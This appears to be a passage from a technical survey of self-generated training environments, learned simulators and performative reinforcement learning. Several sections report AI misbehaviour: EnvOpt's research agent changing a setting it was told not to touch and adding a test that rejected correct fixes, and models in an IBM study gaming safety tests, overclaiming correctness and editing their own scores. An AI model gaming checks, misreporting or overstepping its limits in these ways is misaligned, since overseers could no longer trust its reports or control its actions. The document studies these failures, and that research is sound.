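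A policy rewritten for the newest level may fail on older ones. COvolve therefore keeps every policy and level. In each round, the language model proposes several rewrites of the current policy and the program keeps the one that does best on the newest level. It then runs every policy on every level, 100 times each, and records the success rates in a table whose entry $m_{ij}$ belongs to policy $i$ and level $j$. From this table it computes the mixture of policies with the best worst case:

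$$p^\star \in \arg\max_{p}\, \min_{j} \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}$$

The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode, choosing policy $i$ with probability $p_i$. Finally, the language model proposes several modified versions of the latest level, and the program keeps the one on which this mixture does worst.

Take two policies and two levels, with these success rates:

| | Old level | New level |
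|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| New policy | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An agent that keeps only the new policy succeeds 40% of the time on the old level. If it uses the old policy a third of the time, it succeeds 60% of the time on each level, which is the highest worst-case rate any mixture of the two can reach. Mixing preserves old skills but doesn't combine them with new ones, because the agent draws its policy before it sees the level. A single policy that could tell the levels apart would succeed 100% of the time on the old level and 80% on the new one.

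As the collection of levels grew, the latest policy did worse on earlier levels, while the equilibrium mixture continued to perform well. The evidence from unfamiliar environments is weaker. In a CARLA town not used in training, the equilibrium mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the latest policy 62%, and an equal mixture of all policies 13%. In three standard mazes, the latest policy and the equilibrium mixture both succeeded every time. These averages come from two training runs.

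A zero-sum teacher would normally make levels unsolvable by walling in the goal, a problem that regret-based teachers avoid. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by letting the language model build and vary levels only with predefined helper functions that keep them solvable.

### One model on both sides

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model as both teacher and student, with no human-written questions. Its tasks are about short programs. The model proposes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second number. With the input [3, 1, 2], the output is 2. The model can then practise three skills:

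- predicting the output from the program and the input;
- finding an input that produces a given output, where any input that works counts as correct;
- writing a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs, some of which stay hidden until the test.

Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs without an error, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice. The model then tries to solve the task several times. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer as solver. Its reward as proposer is $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate, or 0 if $\bar r$ is 0 or 1. A task solved once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver almost always fails. GenEnv's teacher would instead earn more for the task solved four times.

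Training with Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1, and on coding benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. But Llama 3.1 8B gained less from Absolute Zero (3.2 points) than from an existing method with human-selected questions (4.5 points).

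*Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also has one model act as both agent and environment, but the model writes no new tasks. As the agent, it predicts what it will see after each action. The method multiplies the prediction score by the success score, so accurate predictions increase the reward for actions that led to success but add nothing to the reward for a failed attempt. As the environment, the model reads its failed attempts, identifies the type of mistake, and selects existing tasks where it made similar mistakes for more practice. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way completed 90.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. Misjudging why an attempt failed wastes some practice but can't change what counts as success.

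### Rebuilding the workspace of a fixed agent

The systems above change the environment to train an agent. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ENVOPT*, published in November 2026, instead leave the agent alone and improve the place where it works. In the language of configurable MDPs, the policy stays fixed and only the environment moves. They call an environment "stationary" if many tasks share the same or similar material, such as a company's messages or a code repository. Let $I$ be the information it contains and $E(I)$ the form in which the agent meets it. EnvOpt looks for the form that makes the agent cheapest to run:

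$$E^* = \arg\min_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{cost}(T, E(I), x)\big]$$

where $T$ is the target agent and $x$ a task drawn at random. The formula leaves out the quality of the work, which enters through a separate check.

A second agent, the research agent, rebuilds the environment. On AutomationBench, a collection of office tasks in about 47 simulated apps, Claude Opus 4.8 was the research agent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the target agent. At each step, the research agent receives the current environment, 20 new training tasks and a budget for test runs. It runs the target agent, reads the logs, edits the environment and runs the target agent again. It keeps an edit if the cost falls and the work looks no worse. The program then tests the new environment on separate validation tasks. If the cost rose, or the pass rate fell by more than a set tolerance, the program restores the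 previous environment and stops.

The research agent wrote code that fetches emails and other records before the target starts and lays them out as plain text. It also wrote a cheat sheet of the commands for common actions, such as posting a message. Li and colleagues then ran five models on 200 unseen tasks, in the original environment and in the one rebuilt for Haiku 4.5:

| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Cost before | Cost after |
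|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.33% | 16.67% | $42.36 | $11.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20.7% | 32.8% | $4.83 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 19.17% | 24.67% | $17.42 | $1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.50% | 33.33% | $358.13 | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.83% | 35.17% | $236.18 | $75.26 |

Haiku 4.5's cost fell by 72.7%, although it still failed five tasks in six. The environment also suited models it was not built for, and every model became at least 68% cheaper to run. The strongest model's pass rate barely rose, presumably because it could already navigate the original environment.

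When Li and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 the new tools but left the data in its old form, its cost fell to $15.75 and its pass rate rose only to 6.33%. This suggests that the tools produced most of the saving, while reorganising the data produced most of the improvement in pass rate. The rebuilding cost about $150, which the savings would cover after roughly 110 tasks with Opus 4.8 or nearly 1,000 with Haiku 4.5.

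Li and colleagues hid the training tasks' verifiers from the research agent so that it could not cut costs by writing the answers into the environment. Because the agent could not see the grades, it had to judge quality in some other way. On Workspace-Bench, a set of tasks in simulated office workers' folders, it sometimes relied on answer length or the presence of keywords, which often hurt performance on unseen tasks. The researchers added an instruction against this.

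On the same benchmark, the research agent tried to change the target's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, even though its instructions had put the target's model and software off limits. The change did not affect the final tests, because only the environment folder survives a step, but it could have misled the research agent about which of its edits were working. The instructions for this benchmark and two others also said that without a 20% saving, the project would lose its funding and the team would be gone. It is unknown whether this pressure contributed, because Li and colleagues did not compare these instructions with a calmer version.

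A simple mistake lasted longer on Data-Eng-Bench, a set of database tasks. In step 1, the research agent wrote a tool that split database commands at every semicolon, including those inside quoted text. The bug was discovered only in step 5, although the paper's cost table lists four steps for this benchmark. Until then, the target had no sign that the tool had corrupted its command, so it attributed the error to its own work and spent money redoing it. Validation did not catch the bug because the environment as a whole was still cheaper than before.

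In a code repository called Bleve, the research agent added a test that rejected any fix containing a certain piece of code. The test saved time on the tasks the research agent had seen, but on the next set it rejected some correct fixes, and the target had to find ways around it.

### When the tests are wrong

EnvOpt's target does not learn, so a bad test does no further harm once it is removed. In GenEnv, the agent trains on the results, and the teacher learns to write more tasks like those that earned it a high reward.

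GenEnv's teacher gets the same reward for a 50% success rate whether a task is difficult or its test is broken. Suppose the teacher writes ten variations of a task that the agent can already solve. If the reference answers are correct, the agent scores ten out of ten, and the batch drops out of the teacher's update. If five of the reference answers are wrong, the same agent scores five out of ten, and the teacher gets the maximum reward and trains on the batch as a good example. If the agent happens to give one of the wrong reference answers, its own update makes that answer more likely.

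Loopholes can spread in the same way. If the verifier accepts a trick that the agent finds half the time, the teacher is again rewarded for writing similar tasks. A teacher that learns can therefore copy a loophole into thousands of new tasks, which cannot happen when the set of tasks is fixed.

Whether an agent that learns one trick also misbehaves elsewhere is a separate question. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented in 2026. The team built four training environments with deliberate loopholes:

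- Harmful requests came in one writing style during safety tests and in another style elsewhere. Models learned to refuse only in the style of the tests.
- Models reported whether their own answers were correct, and an auditor checked only some of the reports. When audits were rare, the models claimed to be right regardless.
- A score for summaries counted words shared with a reference text. Models raised this score while their summaries became less useful and coherent.
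- Models submitted code in a file that also contained a field for the score. They learned to edit the score.

The second result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for claiming success, but −1 if an audit exposes the claim as false. If the auditor checks one report in ten, the agent averages 0.8 for a false claim and gets 0 for admitting the error.

Models that had learned one exploit often applied it to other tasks or found new exploits faster. Training a second model on the first one's outputs also made the second model cheat more, which matters for systems in which each generation of a model helps to train the next. However, the researchers planted these loopholes themselves, so their study does not show how often a language model leaves one in an environment by accident.

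Some evidence suggests that agents get better at finding loopholes with practice. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models trained on realistic regulations kept finding new loopholes after earlier ones were closed, and the skill carried over to unfamiliar environments.

The evidence on whether reward hacking leads to broader misbehaviour is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested two OpenAI models that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks, one through reinforcement learning and the other by imitating examples. The models showed some misaligned behaviours, but both scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. In the model that had learned from examples, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model. Reward hacking may therefore have changed something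 that the main test did not detect, but it did not make these models broadly malicious.

An agent can also become less safe without anyone training it on a loophole. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience, including agents built on strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some behaved less safely as they accumulated memories of past tasks. Others introduced security weaknesses when they created tools and reused them later. EnvOpt's semicolon bug was a similar but harmless problem, in which an agent kept relying on a faulty tool that another agent had left in its workspace.

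Zhao and colleagues also report that the version of Absolute Zero based on Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". They recommend further work on safety during training. The same Python checks still applied to this model's answers, but they tested only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it.

### Verifiers the learner cannot change

Zhao and colleagues nonetheless make a good case that running code can keep a self-training loop grounded. In Absolute Zero, the model chooses the question but the interpreter computes the answer, so the model can't train on a wrong answer key it wrote for a program, a risk in GenEnv, where the teacher writes the reference answers. Running code is also harder to game than a neural network that grades answers, because a persuasive explanation does not change a program's output. The check for consistent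 outputs catches only some programs that behave randomly, since such a program may still return the same output twice.

The interpreter can confirm that an answer is correct but not that the question was worth asking, so a proposer that is rewarded more for harder tasks might write long, tedious calculations that teach little. The agent must also be unable to tamper with verification. In IBM's fourth environment, an automatic pipeline evaluated the code, but models still got a high score by editing the field where the score was stored.

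Hu and colleagues take a more cautious approach in SEAL, adapting only the hints that the agent sees during training and keeping the tasks, tools, reward and verifier fixed. A set of rules classifies each mistake, for instance as a missing tool call or a wrong final state, and the most common mistakes determine which hints appear in later rounds. After the failed flight search, a hint might tell the agent to resolve the missing prerequisite before trying again, without giving the airport codes. The rules also give attempts more weight in the agent's update when their mistakes have a clear remedy.

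The judge is a set of rules rather than a language model because rules give the same result every time and are based on what the tools did. A learned judge could bring back the circular feedback that the rules are meant to avoid. An AI assistant judged 60 cases without knowing the rules' verdicts and agreed with 57 of those verdicts.

The final test has no hints, so it is no easier than before. Qwen2.5-7B completed 14% of the test tasks before training, 30.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40.25% after SEAL. With fixed hints and equal weights for all mistakes, it reached 34.75%. Adapting only the hints or only the weights changed this by less than a point, so the rest of SEAL's gain appears to depend on adapting both. But each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

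Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, let a language model write new environments but settle the scoring before it starts. A program first generates a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order each week when storage is limited. A conventional solver finds the best possible result, $u^*$, and the result of a simple default policy, $u_0$. Only then does a language model turn the problem into a setting with a story, a database and at least ten tools. If the agent achieves a result of $u$, its reward is

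$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If the default policy makes a profit of 200 and the best possible profit is 1,000, an agent that makes 800 gets 0.75. No language model takes part in the scoring.

The agent doesn't see the numbers in the problem and has to find them with its tools, for example by looking up the demand for each product. This makes a familiar problem much harder. The starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 0.962 on five kinds of problem when they were written out in full, but only 0.204 on the interactive versions. Training raised the interactive score to 0.815. In one seven-period task, the starting model used 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods together and scored 1.

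The trained model also improved on eight kinds of problem it had not been trained on. In a separate simulation of a year in online retail, its average closing balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844. The gain on a general test of tool use was smaller, from 61.25 to 64.08. Each training environment cost one to three cents to produce.

Solving the problem first removes the usual source of wrong answer keys, but the language model still writes the tools, which may not match the mathematics. Shen and colleagues therefore run each environment before accepting it and, where possible, compare its behaviour with the stored solution. Because the optimum is known, an agent that beats it has found a bug. In a later audit, every sampled environment ran correctly, and no result exceeded its limits.

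With this construction, a model can also write environments that are too hard for it to solve. A frozen copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote tasks in which the agent had to choose among 11 items over 11 periods. An identical copy scored 0.085 on these tasks before training and 0.946 afterwards. The copy that wrote the tasks received the complete problem, while the copy solving them started with almost no information. The method depends on a solver that can find the best result in advance. Such solvers exist for stock control and delivery routes, but not for much of the work people want agents to do, such as writing a useful summary.

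## Training inside a simulator that is itself learned

Shen and colleagues could check their environments because a program had already solved the underlying problem. For a walking robot, or a video game that the agent sees only as images, there is often no program to start from, only recordings of what happened after each action. A neural network can learn from these recordings to predict the next state, and so serve as a learned simulator, or world model. (A language model that generates the replies to an agent's tool calls does the same job in text.)

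### The loop between data, simulator and policy

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, describe a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy in the real environment and stores what it did and saw.
2. A learning algorithm fits a simulator $\hat P$ to the stored data.
3. The policy trains inside the simulator. This raises $J(\pi, \hat P)$ and, if the simulator is good enough, the real return $J(\pi, P)$.
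4. The agent takes the new policy back to step 1.

The policy is partly responsible for how the simulator changes from round to round, because it determines which transitions enter the data.

New data will correct a simulator that overrates an action, but not necessarily one that underrates it. Suppose the simulator of the crossroads has a separate estimate for each action, and in reality $a$ reaches Good 80% of the time and $b$ 20%. If a few lucky trials raise the estimate for $b$ to 90%, the policy picks $b$, the next round of data corrects the estimate, and the policy switches to $a$. But if unlucky trials lower the estimate for $a$ to 10%, and the estimate for $b$ is correct, the policy picks $b$ and never tries $a$ again. The simulator is then right about everything the policy does, and the return stays at 0.95 instead of 3.79. As one remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding the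 agent for reaching real situations that the simulator predicts badly.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment

The system in *World Models* has three parts:

- V, the vision model, compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, $z_t$.
- M, the memory model, is the simulator. From $z_t$, the action $a_t$ and its own internal memory $h_t$, it produces a probability distribution for the next list, $z_{t+1}$.
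- C, the controller, is the policy. It computes the action from $z_t$ and $h_t$ with a single layer of weights.

In the Doom experiment, V had about 4.4 million parameters, M had 1.7 million and C had only 1,088. C was small enough to train with CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that Newatia and colleagues later used for robot bodies.

In the game, the agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 trials counts as a solution. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained V and M on them. M also learned to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame, so it could replace the game completely. They then trained C inside M and tested it in the real game, and they needed only one pass through the loop.

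In early experiments, however, C learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated episodes. If a fireball began to form, C moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither works in the real game. M was trained on random play, and C had found situations outside that data where M's predictions were wrong. C also received M's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

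Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. M's distribution for the next frame has several peaks, one of which may correspond to a monster firing and another to it staying put. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, determines how often M picks the less likely outcomes. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures, with these average scores and standard deviations:

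| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. C therefore got a nearly perfect score in the simulator without learning to dodge, and in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averages 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and C beat the best score on the public leaderboard (820). At 1.30, training became so hard that C's score in the real game fell.

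The controller that scored highest in the simulator scored lowest in the real game. Choosing by simulator score alone would have led to the worst of the five temperatures, so finding a good one requires tests in the real game.

### Why some exploitable errors always remain

A more accurate simulator would have removed this particular exploit. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploits remain possible as long as the simulator has errors that affect how policies rank. The paper calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round:

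$$J(\pi, \hat P) > J(\pi', \hat P) \quad \text{but} \quad J(\pi, P) < J(\pi', P)$$

If the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, and there are finitely many states and actions, the simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or all policies have the same return in one of the two. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it form a wrongly ranked pair. If no such change exists, the two rankings must be identical, except when all policies have the same return in the simulator or in reality. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

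A simulator can have errors and still rank every policy correctly. If the real $p$ at the crossroads is 0.8 and the simulator uses 0.6, all its returns are wrong, but picking $a$ more often is better in both the simulator and the real environment. In larger problems, a simulator with errors is unlikely to rank every policy correctly.

The size of the possible mistake depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective number of steps that count, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in any state. Rearranging the paper's formula shows that the simulator and reality can each prefer a different policy by a margin of at most

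$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta\, H (H-1)}{1 + \delta (H-1)}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, this margin is 0.8 out of a maximum return of 10 when $H = 10$, and 50 out of 100 when $H = 100$. An error of 1% per step therefore does little harm over short horizons but can do severe harm over long ones.

The formula is hard to apply to a neural network because $\delta$ is the error in the worst state, while tests usually measure the average error over recorded states. The theorem also shows only that wrongly ranked pairs exist, not that training will find them, although it did in Doom.

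### The most accurate simulator need not give the best policy

Simulators are usually trained to predict accurately, while policies are trained to earn reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the resulting problem, which is that a more accurate simulator can produce a worse policy. Suppose the real $p$ is 0.6, and one simulator has 0.45 while another has 0.95. The first is closer to the truth, but its best policy is $b$, which has a real return of 1.89, while the second's best policy is $a$, which earns 2.84. Errors matter if they change the choice of action, and some large errors may be in states that the policy never visits.

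Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found this mismatch in versions of the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh trained policies inside many versions of the simulator and tested them in a separate physics program. Eighteen versions were copies of the published simulator, trained further on data from the test program. All 18 predicted that program's physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall over or stand still, including one that predicted a single step ahead more accurately than the original.

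The simulators trained from scratch had little training data. Their main training set contained 7,991 transitions, compared with the 6 million reported in the original paper, and the robot never falls in the recording. Singh's tests of whether any accuracy measure predicts good policies were also inconclusive, and they covered only one robot trotting on flat ground, with no hardware tests. They show that higher accuracy does not guarantee a better policy, but accuracy may still matter.

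Choosing what to measure is part of the difficulty. A policy uses the simulator for a hundred steps or more, and each prediction is the input for the next, so small errors can grow. Simulators trained on their own multi-step predictions predicted better at 368 steps on all ten recorded episodes, while those trained one step at a time predicted better one step ahead. When Singh deleted 30% of a simulator's weights, the simulator kept 90% of its skill one step ahead but only 39% after two seconds.

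### One objective for the simulator and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, attack the mismatch directly by training the simulator and the policy on the same quantity. For any policy $\pi$, any simulator $\hat P$ and positive rewards $r_t$, they prove that

$$\log J(\pi, P) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( (1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log \frac{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma) \right)\right]$$

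The left side is the logarithm of the real return, and the right side is an average over simulated episodes. The first term in that average is the logarithm of the reward. The second is a penalty for unrealistic steps. For example, a transition that is twice as likely in the simulator as in reality gets a penalty of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The third term adds up to a constant.

We can write the real return as an average over simulated episodes if we weight each episode by its probability in reality divided by its probability in the simulator. The bound then follows because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

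A policy that exploits the simulator's errors must pass through unrealistic transitions, which incur the penalty. Raising the right side, by improving either the policy or the simulator, therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return.

The simulator that makes this minimum highest is usually not the most accurate one. Take a single gamble, with no discounting, that pays 4 or 1 with equal probability, so that its real average is 2.5:

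| Simulated chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff in the simulator | Minimum that the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| 95% | 3.85 | 2.28 |

The best choice is the optimistic 80%, which weights each outcome's probability by its payoff. The simulator's average payoff of 3.40 is too high, but the penalty removes exactly the excess. In longer problems, the bound is generally somewhat below the true value even with the best simulator.

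Since the real probabilities are unknown, Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones. If the classifier gives a transition a probability $C$ of being real, the penalty term is approximately $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, which is about −2.2 when $C = 0.1$. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy on simulated experience and updating the simulator and classifier, and occasionally collects new real data.

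On a small grid with random disturbances, this method learned faster than a standard algorithm that had the correct transition model. In the learned simulator, the disturbances pushed the agent towards the goal, which probably helped it find the reward. In another test, the simulator was too coarse to represent the obstacles. The agent went around them when the penalty was used, but tried to walk through a wall without it.

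In the experiments with simulated robots, the researchers removed the penalty from the policy's reward because it hurt performance, and kept only the new way of training the simulator. The penalty discourages the agent from going where the simulator is inaccurate, but an agent that is still collecting data needs to go there. Without the penalty, the method matched MBPO, a leading method that trains its simulator for accuracy, on three walking and running tasks and beat it on four tasks with a robotic hand. However, this version no longer maximises the bound, so these results don't test the guarantee. Even the full method loses the guarantee if the classifier is wrong.

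*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead proposes training the simulator against an adversary. The adversary searches for the policy whose simulated return differs most from its real return, and the simulator is trained to reduce that difference. If no policy's simulated return is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy that does best in the simulator has a real return within $2\varepsilon$ of the best policy's. Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. However, the adversarial method requires knowing the real returns of the adversary's policies.

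### Dreamer and Genie

Minecraft has been the main test for the Dreamer series of agents. In 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* presented DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game from scratch, without human data or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. DreamerV3 kept collecting new data from the real game, for up to 100 million steps.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never played the real game during training. The simulator first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Next, the system learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, reinforcement learning improved the policy inside the simulator, which stayed fixed.

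In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds in 0.7% of games. An agent that started from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. A Minecraft player with some experience needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 was still far below human level. But practice in the simulator improved its play in the real game, and its advantage over imitation grew with the difficulty of the goal.

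Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to perform 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulator, such as building a wall. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft simulator, which tended to add large structures that no one had built. Dreamer 4's simulator uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and it sometimes changed items in the player's inventory.

The training data also affect how optimistic the simulator becomes. While Dreamer 4 learned to imitate the players, half of its clips showed someone completing a task. The researchers left these clips out of the simulator's training so that it would not predict success too often. Optimism can help in the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, where a penalty offsets it, but Dreamer 4 has no such penalty.

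Reinforcement learning can fail even inside a good simulator. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), a DreamerV3 agent learned four tasks in turn and forgot one. The researchers then froze the simulator and retrained only the policy inside it. Reinforcement learning did not recover the task in any of three runs, but training the policy to imitate its own graded attempts in the same simulator recovered it in all three.

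Google DeepMind's Genie models are more general. They generate a world from a text prompt, and a person or an agent can then move around in it. Google tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent that plays video games, by giving the agent goals in generated worlds. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie did not receive the goals and predicted only what would follow from the agent's actions. InfoQ (2025) reported that SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, could also act in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds that were new to it. Neither test shows that a skill learned in a generated world works outside it.

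Hafner and colleagues considered models like Genie 3 too imprecise about physics and object interactions to train successful agents. Genie 3 also accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, too few controls for Minecraft. Genie 4, announced in October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), adds sound, better physics and more natural human movement. But objects and visual details can still drift over time, which Google acknowledges, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). A policy could learn to exploit this drift, for example by looking away from an obstacle until it disappears.

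Robotics researchers have similar doubts about some simulators. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies in simulation and rewards them when a small network classifies the simulated state as a success. The researchers did not train this classifier for one simulator, A2World, because they judged it too inaccurate for optimising a policy. A learned reward also gives the policy a second network to exploit, because the policy can learn to reach states that the classifier mistakes for success.

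### How well the defences work

Randomness, which Ha and Schmidhuber used, makes it harder for a policy to rely on any single prediction. A more targeted defence is to train several predictors and subtract their disagreement from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Predictors tend to disagree more where they had little data, so the policy loses reward for entering unfamiliar states. The follow-up to the Robotic World Model uses five predictors this way, and policies trained only on recorded data transferred to a physical robot.

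Singh measured how well this disagreement reflects the real error. Over 100 steps, it ranked predictions by reliability very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it greatly understated the size of the error. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. One likely reason is that the five predictors share most of their network and so make many of the same mistakes. The penalty can steer a policy away from the worst regions, but it is not a reliable safety margin.

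MOReL (2020) is stricter. When a transition is highly uncertain, it sends the agent to a state the agent can never leave. The method has a strong guarantee about the resulting policy's return, but it still has to detect where the simulator is uncertain.

Dreamer 4 instead penalises the policy during training for moving away from a frozen copy that imitates human players. The simulator was trained on recordings of such players, so its predictions should be better when the policy behaves like them. But the policy may then miss a good strategy that no one in the recordings tried.

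A fixed simulator fails most often in states that the policy starts visiting after it changes, so fresh real data address the cause of the problem. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a robotics system that runs each updated policy and trains the simulator on the results. This returns to the original loop and requires running a half-trained policy on a robot, which is often unsafe.

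New data can also make a simulator worse for training. Singh found that 20 update steps on data from the test physics, at the original learning rate, were enough to stop the published simulator from producing policies that could walk, even though its predictions had improved. Singh also tested two warning signs that require no new recordings: how fast small errors grow, and whether simulated joint positions match the simulated joint speeds. Neither worked as an alarm while the simulator was running. A simpler check, running a known walking policy in each simulator, ranked the simulators well in a secondary test. This check requires a working policy, and it does not show how the simulator will respond to a new policy that moves differently.

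## When the environment reacts to the deployed policy

The real environment can change once a policy is in use. With a learned simulator, only the simulator changes from round to round, because the policy collects the data it is trained on. Drivers take different roads when a navigation service reroutes traffic, and pedestrians learn how self-driving cars behave. A policy that was optimal for last year's traffic may do poorly in the traffic it has since caused.

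Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this problem for forecasts in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. They call such a forecast performative. Mandal and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M_\pi$, in which only the transition model and the reward function depend on $\pi$.

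### Stable and optimal policies

Let $J(\pi, M_{\pi'})$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in the environment that policy $\pi'$ has produced. The word "best" now has two meanings:

$$\pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, M_\pi), \qquad \pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, M_{\pi_S})$$

The performatively optimal policy $\pi_O$ has the highest return once we count the environment's reaction to each policy. The performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ is the best one for the environment that its own deployment has produced, if that environment then stays fixed. (Decision theorists have a similar concept, the ratifiable policy, for environments that predict the agent.)

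*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates both concepts to game theory. An optimal choice corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the learner moves first, and a stable choice corresponds to a Nash equilibrium.

An example from Mandal and colleagues shows how the two can differ. There is one state and two actions, and the agent plays action $a$ with probability $\theta$. Action $a$ pays $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ and action $b$ pays $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$, so playing $a$ more often makes $a$ less rewarding and $b$ more rewarding. The average reward per step is

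$$\theta\big(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta\big) + (1-\theta)\big(\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta\big) = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta - 2\varepsilon\theta^2$$

which is highest at $\theta = \tfrac14$, where it equals $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Probability of $a$ | $a$ pays | $b$ pays | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
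| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

Always playing $b$ is stable because both actions then yield 0.50, so the agent gains nothing by changing. It is the only stable policy, since $b$ yields more than $a$ whenever $\theta$ is above zero.

The optimal policy, $\theta = \tfrac14$, is not stable. An agent that collects data while following it finds that the reward is 0.55 for $b$ and 0.45 for $a$, so it expects to raise its average from 0.525 to 0.55 by always playing $b$. But once it does, the reward for $b$ falls to 0.50, and the agent is worse off than before. In its new data, the two actions look equally good, so it has no reason to return to $\theta = \tfrac14$.

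The loss here is only 0.025 per step, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in forecasting, stable solutions can be far from optimal.

### Repeated retraining

The usual response to a changing environment is to retrain. The operator deploys a policy, observes the environment, trains the best policy for it, and deploys that one:

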